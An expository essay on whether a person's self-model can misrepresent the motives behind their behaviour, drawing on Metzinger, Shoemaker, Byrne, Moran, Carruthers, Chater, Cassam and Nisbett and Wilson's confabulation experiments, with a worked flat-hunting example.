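# Whether an agent's self-model can come apart from the motives that drive its behaviour

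## What self-models and motives are, and how they can differ

*Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (Martin, 2020) describes a senior executive who works as a high-level consultant and serves on institutional boards. The executive sincerely reports having no sense of agency (the experience of being the one who decides and acts) and no ability to make a decision.

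A self-model is a system's representation of itself. A person's self-model includes a picture of what they want and why they act. Motives are the states that in fact dispose a person towards one outcome or another. The two often match. For example, someone who goes to the fridge because she is thirsty usually knows it. A divergence is a mismatch between self-model and motives. Philosophers have long argued about whether, how and how often divergences happen, and psychologists have run experiments on the question. Buddhist traditions have their own terms for unnoticed motives, and researchers have begun to test language models for the same mismatch.

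### What a self-model is

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger built a theory of consciousness around the idea of a self-model. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, defines a self-model as an integrated model of a whole system, active inside that system. In a waking person, its conscious part includes bodily sensations, the present emotional state and current thoughts. Sensory signals feed into the model while the brain keeps producing new hypotheses about its own state. On Metzinger's account, the resulting image is more or less adequate for the system's purposes, so it may still be wrong in places where errors do little harm.

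A self-model need not be conscious or contain a "self". Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, describes a four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues built, with eight motorised joints and no description of its own current shape. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records its sensor readings. It then generates 15 candidate models of its body that would explain the readings, and tries the movement on which they disagree most. It repeats this process until the candidates converge, then uses the best one to walk. If someone removes part of a leg, the unexpected readings restart the cycle and the robot learns to limp. Its model fully meets the definition of a self-model, but covers only the body and does not represent what the robot is trying to do.

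Human self-models are also what Metzinger calls transparent. A representation is transparent when its owner cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced it, and so takes it for the thing it represents instead of experiencing it as a representation. Metzinger (2024) adds in *The Elephant and the Blind* that an organism with a transparent self-model identifies with whatever that model currently contains.

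Transparency, in Metzinger's sense, depends on the owner of a mind lacking certain information. This is nearly the reverse of what the word suggests, which is a mind open to its owner's view. An experience can feel direct even when nothing about it is direct, and Metzinger also rejects the inference from "this is immediately given to me" to "I cannot be wrong about this".

Transparency comes in degrees. Metzinger treats the bodily part of the self-model as fully transparent and deliberate reasoning as opaque, because people who reason usually notice that they are having thoughts and that these may be mistaken. Emotions shift between the two, as in his example of trust. While trust lasts, a person takes it as fact that a friend is reliable. If the friend then lets her down, she changes her view of the friend and also recognises that her trust was a representation, and a wrong one. Beliefs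 about one's own motives probably behave in much the same way. "I am doing this for her sake" tends to seem like a plain fact, and the person treats it as a hypothesis only after something has gone wrong.

### What a model contains and what it is a model of

Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, distinguishes two meanings of "a model of": what the model contains and the thing being modelled. His example is a well-known animation in which a silhouetted dancer seems to spin. The viewer's model contains a dancer turning in three dimensions, but the thing being modelled is a pattern of changing pixels on a flat screen. Viewers still see the dancer even when they know there isn't one.

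Phantom limbs also show that a self-model can include a body part the person knows is missing. Metzinger retells the case of Philip, a patient of the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, who for years had felt his missing left arm as present but frozen. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where the left would have been, and asked him to move both. Philip felt the missing arm move, including at the elbow and wrist, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. He knew that he had no left arm, but this knowledge did not remove the arm from his self-model.

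Byrnes applies the distinction to decisions. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* he uses "active self" for something he finds in most people's self-models, an inner someone whom they picture as the root cause of everything they do by free will. He argues that the self-model represents a brain running through its processes, and that nothing in the brain corresponds to that inner someone. This last claim is contestable, but the distinction requires only that the contents of a self-model be distinct from the system it describes. The distinction also clears up a verbal puzzle about people like the executive. Someone whose self-model contains no "self" still has a self-model, because the model still represents the system that carries it.

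### What a motive is

A motive is a state that disposes a system towards some outcome, whether or not the system represents that state. People disagree about whether it must dispose the system to *act*. Everyday talk confuses motives with at least three other things, and a single case is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a man phones his mother every Sunday at six. Asked why, he says she gets lonely, which is his stated reason. He also thinks a son should keep in touch and wants to be that sort of son, which is a goal he endorses. Towards six he notices a slight heaviness, which is a feeling. Then his mother stops reproaching him for the weeks he misses, and within two months he has stopped calling, though she is as lonely as before. He had been calling mostly to avoid reproach. His stated reason, goal and feeling might each have been a clue to that motive, but nobody could have identified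 it from them alone.

Reasons, goals and feelings can still be genuine and affect what a person does. The reason he gives may name the motive exactly, and a goal he endorses is often a motive too. A motive differs from the others because whether it exists depends on the person's dispositions, including what he would do if the loneliness or the reproaches were removed.

Byrnes offers an account of why people's motives can differ from the goals they endorse. He uses "valence" for how much a thought attracts or repels, and holds that a thought with positive valence prompts planning towards whatever the thought is about. A person can also think about herself having that thought, and this reflective thought has its own valence. For example, a smoker may find the idea of a cigarette attractive but the idea of herself craving one repellent. On Byrnes's account, people most readily attribute a want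 to the active self when the reflective thought attracts them, and they describe such motivations as their desires. They describe the motivations they dislike finding in themselves as urges that come over them from outside. Both arise in the same brain, and an urge can drive behaviour as effectively as a desire can.

Byrnes also suggests that people say someone wants a thing when they cannot predict her movements but can predict where the movements will end. An onlooker cannot predict the path of a coffee drinker's hand, but can predict that she will drink the coffee. Byrnes thinks that small children learn this pattern by watching people and animals and then apply it to their own minds. If so, the "wanting" in a self-model is a learned concept, and a motive is whatever state that concept succeeds or fails in referring to.

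### From motive to self-description

A self-description is what a system says about itself. It can be wrong about a motive because the self-model doesn't represent the motive accurately, or because what the system says doesn't match its self-model.

A woman who has left her job tells an interviewer that she wanted a new challenge, though she believes she left over the pay. She is lying, because her words don't match her self-model. That evening she honestly tells a friend that she left over the pay. But the company had offered her a rise, which she turned down, and she would have stayed on her old salary under a different manager. Her words now match her self-model, but her self-model is wrong about her motive. A lie is a statement the speaker doesn't believe, so lying can only create a mismatch between self-model and speech. It can make the self-model itself wrong only if the speaker comes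 to believe the lie.

So even the best test of sincerity shows only whether people believe what they say about their motives. The friend could establish beyond doubt that the woman meant every word and still not know why she resigned.

The link between an agent's motives and its self-model depends on where the self-model gets its information. Some may come from introspection, which is any process that informs a system about its own mental states in a way unavailable to outsiders. The rest comes from sources open to anyone, such as observing the agent's behaviour, hearing what others say about the agent, and applying common beliefs about why people behave that way. A self-model built entirely from these public sources could still be accurate, and the agent might not notice that introspection had contributed nothing.

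A speaker can misreport their self-model without being dishonest. They may lack the words, or shorten the story to suit the listener. Metzinger also describes theory contamination, in which assumptions that people have absorbed shape how they perceive and think, and later how they put an experience into words. Someone raised to believe that every act has one real reason will give one, even if they acted for three. Theory contamination can distort both the self-model and the speaker's report of it.

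Metzinger points out that there is sometimes no fact about how a person experienced something, and that people who do not notice this may still report something definite. His example is the boundary of one's body, which may be neither sharply felt nor felt to be missing. Something similar may be true of motives. A man asked why he picked one of six identical mugs may have had no view until he was asked, and then have one at once. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false account of why they acted, without knowing they made it up. In such a case the question may have prompted the entry in his self-model, so it is a simplification to say that motives shape the self-model, which then shapes speech.

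### Four kinds of divergence

A self-model can leave out a motive. Suppose a man walks home by the longer road and believes he does it for exercise, which is partly true. He takes that road only on days when he and his wife have bills to discuss. Putting off the discussion is also one of his motives, but his self-model doesn't include it.

A self-model can include an invented motive, one that the agent does not have. Suppose a woman believes that she wants to learn Italian. The textbook has been on her shelf for six years. She does not open it when she has a free week, does not miss it when she lends it out, and has no desire to take lessons when a colleague offers them. She seems to have no motive that matches her belief, but from outside it is hard to tell an invented motive from one that is real and very weak.

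A self-model can include the right motives but misjudge their relative strength. A shopper buys a fair-trade coffee and thinks she does so mainly for the growers and a little for the taste. When the company changes the blend, she switches to another brand without checking where its beans come from. Both motives were real, but taste was the stronger one.

A self-model can include a motive, perhaps at its correct strength, but attribute it to the wrong source or owner. For example, a student may believe that his wish to become a lawyer comes from his own ambition, when the prospect of his father's disappointment sustains it. People can also attribute their own motives to something else. Byrnes gives the example of a person who says that her obsessive-compulsive disorder is telling her to buy squirrel repellent, and he notes that speakers mean such remarks more or less literally.

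Clinical cases suggest that the brain assigns ownership and can assign it wrongly. Metzinger lists patients with delusions of control, who no longer experience their own acts of will as theirs, and manic patients, who experience every event in the world as under the control of their will. The rubber-hand illusion produces a similar error about the body in healthy people. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden real hand in synchrony, and the subject comes to feel the rubber hand as her own. When she then tries to point to her real hand, her arm swerves towards the rubber one. These cases show that people can feel that something is theirs when it isn't, or fail to feel that it is theirs when it is. However, they concern limbs and the sense of willing, so they do not show that people misattribute ordinary ambitions.

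### A worked example

A woman is looking for a flat and cares about rent, light and the commute. She scores each flat out of ten on all three, giving cheaper flats a higher score for rent. Her choices follow one set of weights, but she believes they follow another.

| | Rent | Light | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Flat B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Actual weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weights she believes she has | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

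A flat's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the actual weights, flat A totals 5.4 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 7.2 and flat B totals 2.4 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 4.8, so her motives lead her to take A. With the weights in her self-model, flat A totals 1.8 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.8 and flat B totals 0.8 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 6.8, so she expects to take B.

The choice is evidence that her self-model may be wrong, but she need not interpret it that way. She may decide that she made an exception because the rent was so low, which leaves her self-model unchanged. Or she may come to remember flat A as brighter than it seemed when she rated its light 3. If she then sincerely says that she chose it for the light, she is confabulating.

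Many errors in her beliefs about her weights would have gone unnoticed. The flats have the same commute, so only rent and light can make one score higher. If the weight on commute stays at 0.3, flat A wins whenever the weight on rent is above about 0.38. If she had believed her weights were 0.4 for rent and 0.3 for light, she would have been quite wrong about both, but her self-model would still have predicted A, by 6.0 to 5.8. If one flat is better than another in every respect, any set of positive weights predicts the same choice. A person can therefore go for years without facing a decision that reveals such errors.

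A motive she leaves out has a real weight that she believes to be zero, and an invented motive has a believed weight but no real one. She would correct these errors differently from an ordinary error of weight, since she can adjust the weight of a factor she knows about but not of one missing from her list. The table does not show errors about a motive's source. She might know her weights exactly and still think that the 0.6 on rent comes from her own thrift when it comes from her partner's anxiety about money. Her predictions would then be correct for every flat in the city until her partner moved out.

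All this assumes that her weights are stable. If they shift with the weather, or with the order in which she sees the flats, a self-model with a single set of numbers is also wrong because it describes the weights as fixed when she works them out afresh each time.

A statement can also be true when both links fail. Suppose that, before choosing, she tells the letting agent that rent matters most to her, in the hope of a discount. She is lying, since she believes that light matters most, but her statement is true because rent actually matters more to her.

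## The argument that self-models can be wrong about motives, and its critics

The argument for divergence has three premises.

1. A self-model represents motives, and the process that produces it is distinct from those motives.
2. Distinct states can vary independently.
3. Motives can move behaviour without passing through the self-model.

So a self-model can fail to match the motives that drive behaviour.

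Without premise 3, the mismatch might be harmless, because a motive missing from the self-model might have no effect until the agent noticed it. The conclusion is also only that a self-model can be wrong about motives, so someone could accept it and still think that people seldom misjudge theirs.

Few philosophers now hold that people always know their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* gives the example of Kate, who believes she wants to live in the country because a friend whose insight she trusts tells her so. She actually wants to live in the city, but she has never thought about it enough to realise this. Most critics of the argument can accept that Kate is mistaken, but they object to the assumption behind premises 1 and 2 that wanting something is separate from being aware of wanting it.

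### Shoemaker on self-blindness

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker rejects two extreme views in *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II* (1994). One is the Cartesian view that a mind is always accessible to its owner. The other is what he calls the broad perceptual model, on which mental states cause our beliefs about them but exist independently of those beliefs, as trees exist whether or not anyone can see them. Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 accepts something close to the broad perceptual model.

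Shoemaker objects that this model would make "self-blindness" possible. According to Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, Shoemaker's self-blind person has the concepts of belief, desire and intention, and is as rational as anyone else, but can find out about their own mental states only as an outsider would. Shoemaker tries to imagine such a person, whom he calls George.

George has excellent evidence that it is raining, but all the evidence of his own behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. He seems to have grounds for saying "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." This remark is absurd even though both halves could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Because George is rational, he notices the absurdity and doesn't make the remark. He also understands what belief is, so he sees that he should answer yes to "Do you believe it is raining?"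 whenever he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" When he has only a hunch about where his keys are, he says "I believe they are in my office", as other people do. He ends up attributing beliefs to himself whenever a normal person would, and nothing he says or does reveals his condition.

According to a seminar handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), Shoemaker asks how we can be sure that self-blindness isn't the normal human condition if George, the self-blind man, is undetectable. He prefers to conclude that self-blindness is impossible, and he uses this conclusion to argue against the perceptual model. If beliefs were independent of our awareness of them, George should be possible, and since he is not, they are not independent. On Shoemaker's own account, a single brain state can underlie both a belief and the belief that one has it. A rational person with the right concepts who believes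 that it is raining needs nothing more to believe that she believes it.

George's success could also support nearly the opposite conclusion. An objection in another MIT OpenCourseWare handout is that he uses only evidence that anyone could have, yet seems as aware of his own mind as a normal person. Perhaps normal people have no special method either. Kind (2003) argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George may know what he believes without introspecting.

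Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible and asks why. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) offers a parallel. A human who is short-lived by our standards must die before the age of 120, but because of what "short-lived" means, not because of anything about being human. Similarly, rational people may have to be aware of their beliefs because rationality requires it, whatever the nature of belief. On Parrott's account, a rational person drops a belief as soon as she judges that there is no good reason for it. If she knew her beliefs only by watching herself, her judgements about reasons would not change them immediately. Rationality therefore requires first-person access, though the belief and her awareness of it remain two separate states.

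If Parrott is right, premise 2 is too strong, because something else, such as the agent's rationality, can keep two distinct states from varying independently. The premise should be that distinct states can vary independently unless something links them, and the question is then how tight the link is. Parrott describes the link as a disposition to form true beliefs about one's attitudes. Tiredness or distraction can mask this disposition, so there is still plenty of room for error. Other philosophers think that Shoemaker overstates even the need for a link. Fricke, in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, argues that people can rationally revise their beliefs without knowing that they have them, and Cox (2020) reports that philosophers widely reject the view that beliefs about one's mental states are partly made up of those states.

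### Whether Shoemaker's case covers motives

Shoemaker meant his argument to cover desires and intentions as well as beliefs, but the details of George's case depend on a feature of belief. Anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, which is why adding "but I don't believe it" sounds absurd. Motives need not work this way. The man who phoned his mother to avoid her reproaches could have said "I ring her every Sunday, but not because I'm afraid of being told off." That would have been false but not absurd, and being rational would not have been enough for him to notice the mistake.

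Shoemaker also argues that to act intentionally, a person must, at least normally, know what they are trying to do. This seems right. The man knew he was trying to phone his mother, but he was mistaken about why.

Shoemaker's discussion of pain comes closer to motives. He considers someone who finds her pains unpleasant without being aware that she does. If she went to the cupboard for aspirin, she couldn't explain what she was doing, and Shoemaker doubts that she would count as an agent in that behaviour. But people moved by unnoticed motives often have a false explanation ready and go on planning and acting as competently as before, which weakens the case as an objection to premise 3. Shoemaker also accepts that a wounded soldier may not notice his pain until the battle is over, as the University of Notre Dame guide points out. He rules out a person with no introspective access at all,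 but the argument for divergence requires only that access sometimes fails.

Defenders of a necessary link between attitudes and awareness often limit it to certain attitudes. Parrott deals only with attitudes that respond to a person's judgements. Akeel Bilgrami, in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), distinguishes desires that are commitments from desires that are mere urges, and claims the necessary link only for commitments. A person committed to honesty holds herself to it and accepts criticism when she falls short, but she need not treat an urge to flatter her boss in this way. Bilgrami can therefore treat cases of self-ignorance as cases about urges. This may be a good defence of the link between commitments and awareness. But the urge to flatter disposes her to act, so it is a motive, and his thesis is compatible with her being wrong about it.

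People may be wrong even about their own commitments in borderline cases. Parrott adapts an argument by Timothy Williamson about states that change gradually. Suppose a person's confidence in something declines a little each day until it no longer amounts to belief. On the last day that she believes it, she is disposed to think she believes it. The next day her confidence is almost the same and she can't tell the difference, so she will probably still think she believes it and be wrong. A want can fade in the same way. Someone who has been losing interest in her career for a year is likely to think of herself as ambitious for some time after she has stopped being so.

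Another of Parrott's examples supports premise 3. A person notices that he checks his locks more often than he did anywhere else he has lived, walks home unusually fast and keeps glancing over his shoulder. He works out that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. The belief was affecting his behaviour before he knew he had it. Self-models may also shape the motives they describe, and McGeer (2007) attributes people's authority about themselves to their capacity to act as responsible, self-directed agents. Premise 3 is compatible with this, since it requires only that some motives drive behaviour without involving the self-model.

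### Finding out what one wants by looking outward

If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you will probably think about armies and alliances, not about yourself. The British philosopher Gareth Evans pointed this out, and philosophers who build on his observation call their accounts "transparency" accounts. They use the word differently from Metzinger. For them, a question about one's own mind is transparent if one can answer it by answering a question about the world.

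Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, states this method as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Anyone who follows the rule because she takes p to be true already believes p, so her belief about herself is true even if she is wrong about p. Byrne argues in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* that philosophers can and must extend the account to mental states in general. By his later book, he had applied it to perception, desire, intention, emotion, memory, imagination and thought, according to Wright's review, *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020). Evans himself did not claim this. According to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, it isn't clear that he thought the method worked for anything but belief, and he did little to explain why its results count as knowledge.

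Byrne's rule for desire, in *Knowing What I Want*, is roughly that if doing something is a desirable option, one should believe that one wants to do it. Someone choosing between beer and wine works out which they want by considering the drinks. Unlike the rule for belief, this rule has no guarantee of being right, because people can judge something desirable without wanting it. Its reliability depends on how often they want what they judge desirable.

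Richard Moran reaches a similar method through a different argument. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that people can know their attitudes without evidence or self-observation (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moran, Authority and Estrangement*, 2003). On his view, a person who asks what she believes or intends can answer by making up her mind. She can state her answer with an authority that no observer has, because the attitude is hers to settle. Philosophers who share this approach object that basing self-knowledge on evidence turns people into spectators of their own minds. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (Gertler, 2018) defends the evidence-based view against them.

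On Moran's view, a single act of deliberation both forms an attitude and makes it known. This challenges premise 1, but only where deliberation settles what the person wants. Webber (2016) argues that Moran's model can apply to desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them. Someone who decides that a cigarette isn't worth having, for instance, must still find out whether she wants one.

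People who work out what they want by asking what they value will miss some of their desires, most clearly cravings for things they don't think worthwhile. They may also credit themselves with desires they don't have. A man may think that opera is among the best things in life and still be relieved when the performance is sold out. If he consults only his value judgements, his self-model will include a desire to see opera that he lacks. Ashwell (2012) objects that value-based accounts cannot deal satisfactorily with cases where people's value judgements differ from the desires they know themselves to have.

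A defender of transparency can reply that "desirable" covers more than moral or practical worth. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus discusses a hungry diner who studies a menu to find out what she wants. She attends to the food and learns about the pleasure it might give her. If pleasure is one thing that makes an option desirable, the smoker can discover her craving by thinking about the cigarette and how good it would be. In *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, Roche (2023) builds a theory of this general type on Byrne's work and responds to objections. With this broader sense of "desirable", people can probably use the method to discover many of their appetites.

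The method can correctly identify everything someone wants and still leave them wrong about which wants influence their actions most. Suppose the man who phones his mother thinks about her reproaches, finds them horrible, and correctly concludes that he wants to avoid them. He also thinks about her loneliness and correctly concludes that he wants to relieve it. He still doesn't know which want makes him phone her on Sundays. By examining the reproaches and the loneliness more closely, he can learn how bad they are, but not how his behaviour would change if one of them disappeared.

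Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, argues that looking outward to consider whether p is true can create a new belief instead of revealing an old one, and that this method does not give knowledge of beliefs a person holds without currently thinking about them. A similar worry applies to wants. When a colleague asks a woman whether she would like to manage the team, she may consider the job for the first time, find it attractive and truthfully say yes. Her answer is not evidence that ambition explains her long hours over the past two years.

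### Interpretation or inner sense

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *How we know our own minds* (2009) that people learn about their own attitudes much as they learn about other people's, by using the capacity for interpreting others that psychologists call mindreading. He later named this the interpretive sensory-access theory. On this theory, the mindreading faculty uses sensory information to work out what a person believes, wants or intends. When people interpret themselves, that information includes their inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, as well as what they see themselves do.

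A review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews places Carruthers in the tradition of Gilbert Ryle, who held in 1949 that people learn about themselves in principle the same ways they learn about others, though with different amounts of evidence. I have far more evidence about myself, since I am always present and can hear my own inner speech, but on Carruthers's view I still have to interpret that evidence. If the sentence "I should go and see Dad" runs through my head, I must work out whether it is an intention, a twinge of guilt or a line I have been rehearsing for my sister. I usually do this too quickly to notice.

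Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a kind of inner sense instead. *Reading One's Own Mind* (2004) defends special access to one's own mental states, which developmental psychologists had questioned. Nichols and Stich propose a "monitoring mechanism", described in their 2003 book *Mindreading* (excerpted by MIT OpenCourseWare). To report a belief, the mechanism copies the representation from the mind's store of beliefs, places it after the words "I believe that", and puts the result back in the store. The same mechanism, or a parallel one, handles desires and intentions. On this account, the person needs neither interpretation nor evidence about her own behaviour.

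The two theories lead to different predictions.

| | Carruthers | Nichols and Stich |
|---|---|---|
| A person has an attitude but no sensory or behavioural cue to it | She does not attribute it to herself | She can still report it |
| Children learning about a kind of attitude | They recognise it in themselves and in others at about the same age | They may recognise it in themselves first, or in others first |
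| Damage or developmental conditions | Trouble with other minds brings trouble with one's own | People can lose either ability and keep the other |
| Misleading cues | People sincerely report attitudes that they do not have | Monitoring alone would not produce these errors |

Much of the dispute concerns the third row. Nichols and Stich argue that autistic people can have difficulty understanding other minds while keeping track of their own, and that some symptoms of schizophrenia show the reverse. Carruthers disputes both interpretations. Each side can also defend its theory to some extent. A child's early skill in talking about her own wants might come from monitoring, or from having better evidence about herself than about others. Telling these explanations apart requires a test that equalises the evidence.

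The fourth row gives Carruthers his best argument. He relies on experiments in which people confabulate. Nichols and Stich can accept the results by adding that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes monitor themselves directly. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011) argues that confabulation forces his opponents to accept this two-method view. If people use two methods and cannot tell which one they are using, the feeling of direct access is no evidence of direct access. However, this doesn't show that people never have it. A patient who invents a reason when the real cause is hidden from him may still use a different process when he reports that he wants a drink of water. *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) reports Carruthers's claim that his theory leaves few earlier findings unexplained and also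 makes new predictions. The predictions therefore matter more to his argument than any single example of confabulation.

Premises 1 and 2 depend little on whether Carruthers or his opponents are right, because both sides think that something other than the attitude produces the person's belief about it, so the belief can be wrong. They would expect different amounts of error. If Carruthers is right, people should be wrong about a motive when it leaves few sensory traces or when the situation suggests a more respectable one. If Nichols and Stich are right, errors should be rare for any attitude that the monitoring mechanism can copy. The mechanism might copy "to avoid her reproaches" accurately, but a copy of the form "I want to avoid her reproaches" does not record how strong the want is or which actions it explains. Someone with a faultless monitoring mechanism could therefore, like a person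 who uses Byrne's rule, have an accurate list of wants and a mistaken view of which of them matter.

### Chater's challenge

All these authors assume there is a motive for the self-model to get right or wrong. Nick Chater, a British behavioural scientist, rejects that assumption in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He thinks people make up their beliefs and motives as they go along, and that there is no hidden store of them to discover. Collins, in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, quotes him as saying that inner beliefs and desires have never guided people, any more than evil spirits have possessed them. Penguin's summary of the book, *The Mind is Flat*, includes unconscious thought among the things he regards as myths.

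Chater starts with experiments on perception, which suggest that people take in very little of a scene at a time and fill in details when they look for them, even though they feel that they see all of it in colour and detail. He argues that they do the same with their feelings and reasons. When someone is asked why she voted as she did, he says, her brain produces an answer on the spot, and she takes it for a reason she already had. Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, admired this part of the book, which they think shows how deluded people are about their perception, emotions and decisions, but they liked the longer second part less.

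Chater's view implies that self-models can be wrong about motives, even though it seems to undermine the argument for divergence, whose premise 1 requires motives for the self-model to represent. People's self-models contain stable motives, and on his view these don't exist. A man who thinks that a lifelong love of justice explains his career, for example, has a self-model that includes a motive he doesn't have. On Chater's view almost everyone makes this mistake all the time, so he is committed to more divergence than most of his opponents, though only of the kind in which people invent a motive. He would deny that a true motive lies beneath the false one.

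The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein also objects to that last claim. In a review of *The Mind Is Flat*, he writes that his memories form his desires and that unconscious biases help to define who he is. This is his opinion, not evidence, but it points to a better reply. A motive need only dispose someone towards an outcome, so it doesn't have to be a hidden sentence stored in the brain, and a stable pattern in that person's choices can reveal it.

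A hypothetical woman goes out for lunch on 200 working days and chooses the café with the shorter queue on 180 of them. The food, weather and company vary. When colleagues ask about her choice, she gives a different reason each time, such as that the soup looked good or that she fancied a walk. Her colleagues could predict where she will eat tomorrow, and could change her choice by joining the shorter queue. She therefore has a motive that she never mentions, even though Chater may well be right that she makes up each reason on the spot and that her brain contains no instruction to avoid queues. Chater's theory allows for this pattern, since he thinks that people improvise from past experience, which can make their improvisations similar.

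The reply has limits, because some apparent patterns are very narrow. If the woman avoids queues at lunch but waits happily for concerts and buses, "she dislikes waiting" is too broad a description, and her motive may apply only to lunch. Other choices may follow no pattern, in which case Chater's description fits. A few laboratory tasks can't settle how common stable patterns are, as the novelist Chris Beckett argues in his blog post *The Mind is Flat by Nick Chater*. He notes that the experiments Chater favours vary one thing and measure another, deliberately leaving out almost all of the mind's complexity, so it isn't surprising if the mind looks flat. Finding most of the dispositions that this reply depends on would take records of the same person's choices over months, under varied conditions.

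### Cassam on trivial and substantial self-knowledge

Philosophers who argue that people have special knowledge of themselves tend to choose easy examples, which the philosopher Quassim Cassam calls "trivial" self-knowledge. In a blog post, Cassam (2015) mentions knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, or that London is your favourite city. He contrasts these with "substantial" self-knowledge, which covers a person's character, values, emotions and aptitudes, and why she has her attitudes. Substantial self-knowledge matters more to people but lacks the special directness of the trivial kind.

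Cassam thinks philosophers have missed the difference partly because they imagine an ideally rational being, whom he calls *homo philosophicus*. This being believes what the evidence supports and wants what it has reason to want, so it could learn its own attitudes by asking what they ought to be. Real people's beliefs and desires have many kinds of causes and often differ from what they should be, according to a review of Cassam's book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Finding out what they ought to want may therefore tell them little about what they do want. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam concludes that the further people fall short of the ideal, the less rationalist accounts such as Moran's can explain their self-knowledge.

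Given Cassam's distinction, one can accept much of what Shoemaker, Moran and Byrne say and still expect self-models to diverge from motives. Their methods suit questions like "Do you believe it's raining?" and "Do you want the beer or the wine?" Questions about why someone stayed in a marriage or keeps offering to help a rival are substantial, because the answer depends on what that person would have done in other circumstances. The person has usually seen very few of those circumstances, and other people may have seen as many. A wife who watches her husband volunteer for weekend work whenever his parents visit may know better than he does why he volunteers.

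Some philosophers think Cassam draws the line too sharply. *Distinctive substantial self-knowledge and the possibility of self-improvement* (2023) discusses a person who says "I know I want to have a second child" and defends the view that her knowledge can differ in kind from an observer's, even though the matter is substantial. This is plausible for what she wants, because she may have thought hard about it and made up her mind without inferring the answer from her behaviour. It is less plausible for why she wants it. She may want company for her first child, or her feelings may have changed since her sister had twins, and she cannot learn which is true just by deciding that she wants a baby.

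## Experiments that compare stated motives with the causes of behaviour

To show that someone is wrong about why they acted, an experimenter needs evidence of the cause other than the person's own account. One way to get it is to change one feature of a situation for some people but not others. If the two groups then behave differently, the feature caused the difference, and the experimenter can ask people whether they think it affected them.

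Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments of this kind and added some of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They argued that people explain themselves by applying general beliefs about what causes what, and that these explanations are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.

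### Causes that people do not mention

In the best-known of these studies, Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

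They also asked 81 male students to memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, which included Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers.

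Even those students may have been guessing. Suppose 100 students learn "ocean-moon" and 20 name Tide, when 10 would have named it anyway. The word pair then influenced about 10 students. If five students report an influence, what Nisbett and Wilson call the "awareness ratio" is 5 divided by 10, or 50%. The actual ratios for the eight target words ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than had probably experienced it.

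People also credited causes that had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the impact. Students who read the passage only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same effect. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation, because those students could only have relied on general beliefs about what makes a scene moving.

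These studies don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations largely because they expected people to misjudge them. But they also report that their own predictions about which features would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports, so they were not very good at picking such situations. Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests.

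### Whether the shoppers were wrong about their motives

A shopper who picks the right-most stockings wants a good pair and knows it. The stockings' position helped cause her choice, but she wasn't aiming for it. *Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to tell us about. The stockings did not differ in quality, so the shopper was wrong about any difference she saw. But someone who acts on a mistaken judgement can still be right about which judgement they acted on.

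Nisbett and Wilson tentatively suggest that shoppers favoured the garments they saw last because they had a habit of looking at everything before deciding. Such a habit would dispose a shopper towards the right-most pair, so it is a motive in a broad sense, and her explanation leaves it out. But she might have described the habit accurately if someone had asked how she usually shops. The study is therefore good evidence that people overlook causes of their choices, but much weaker evidence that they overlook motives.

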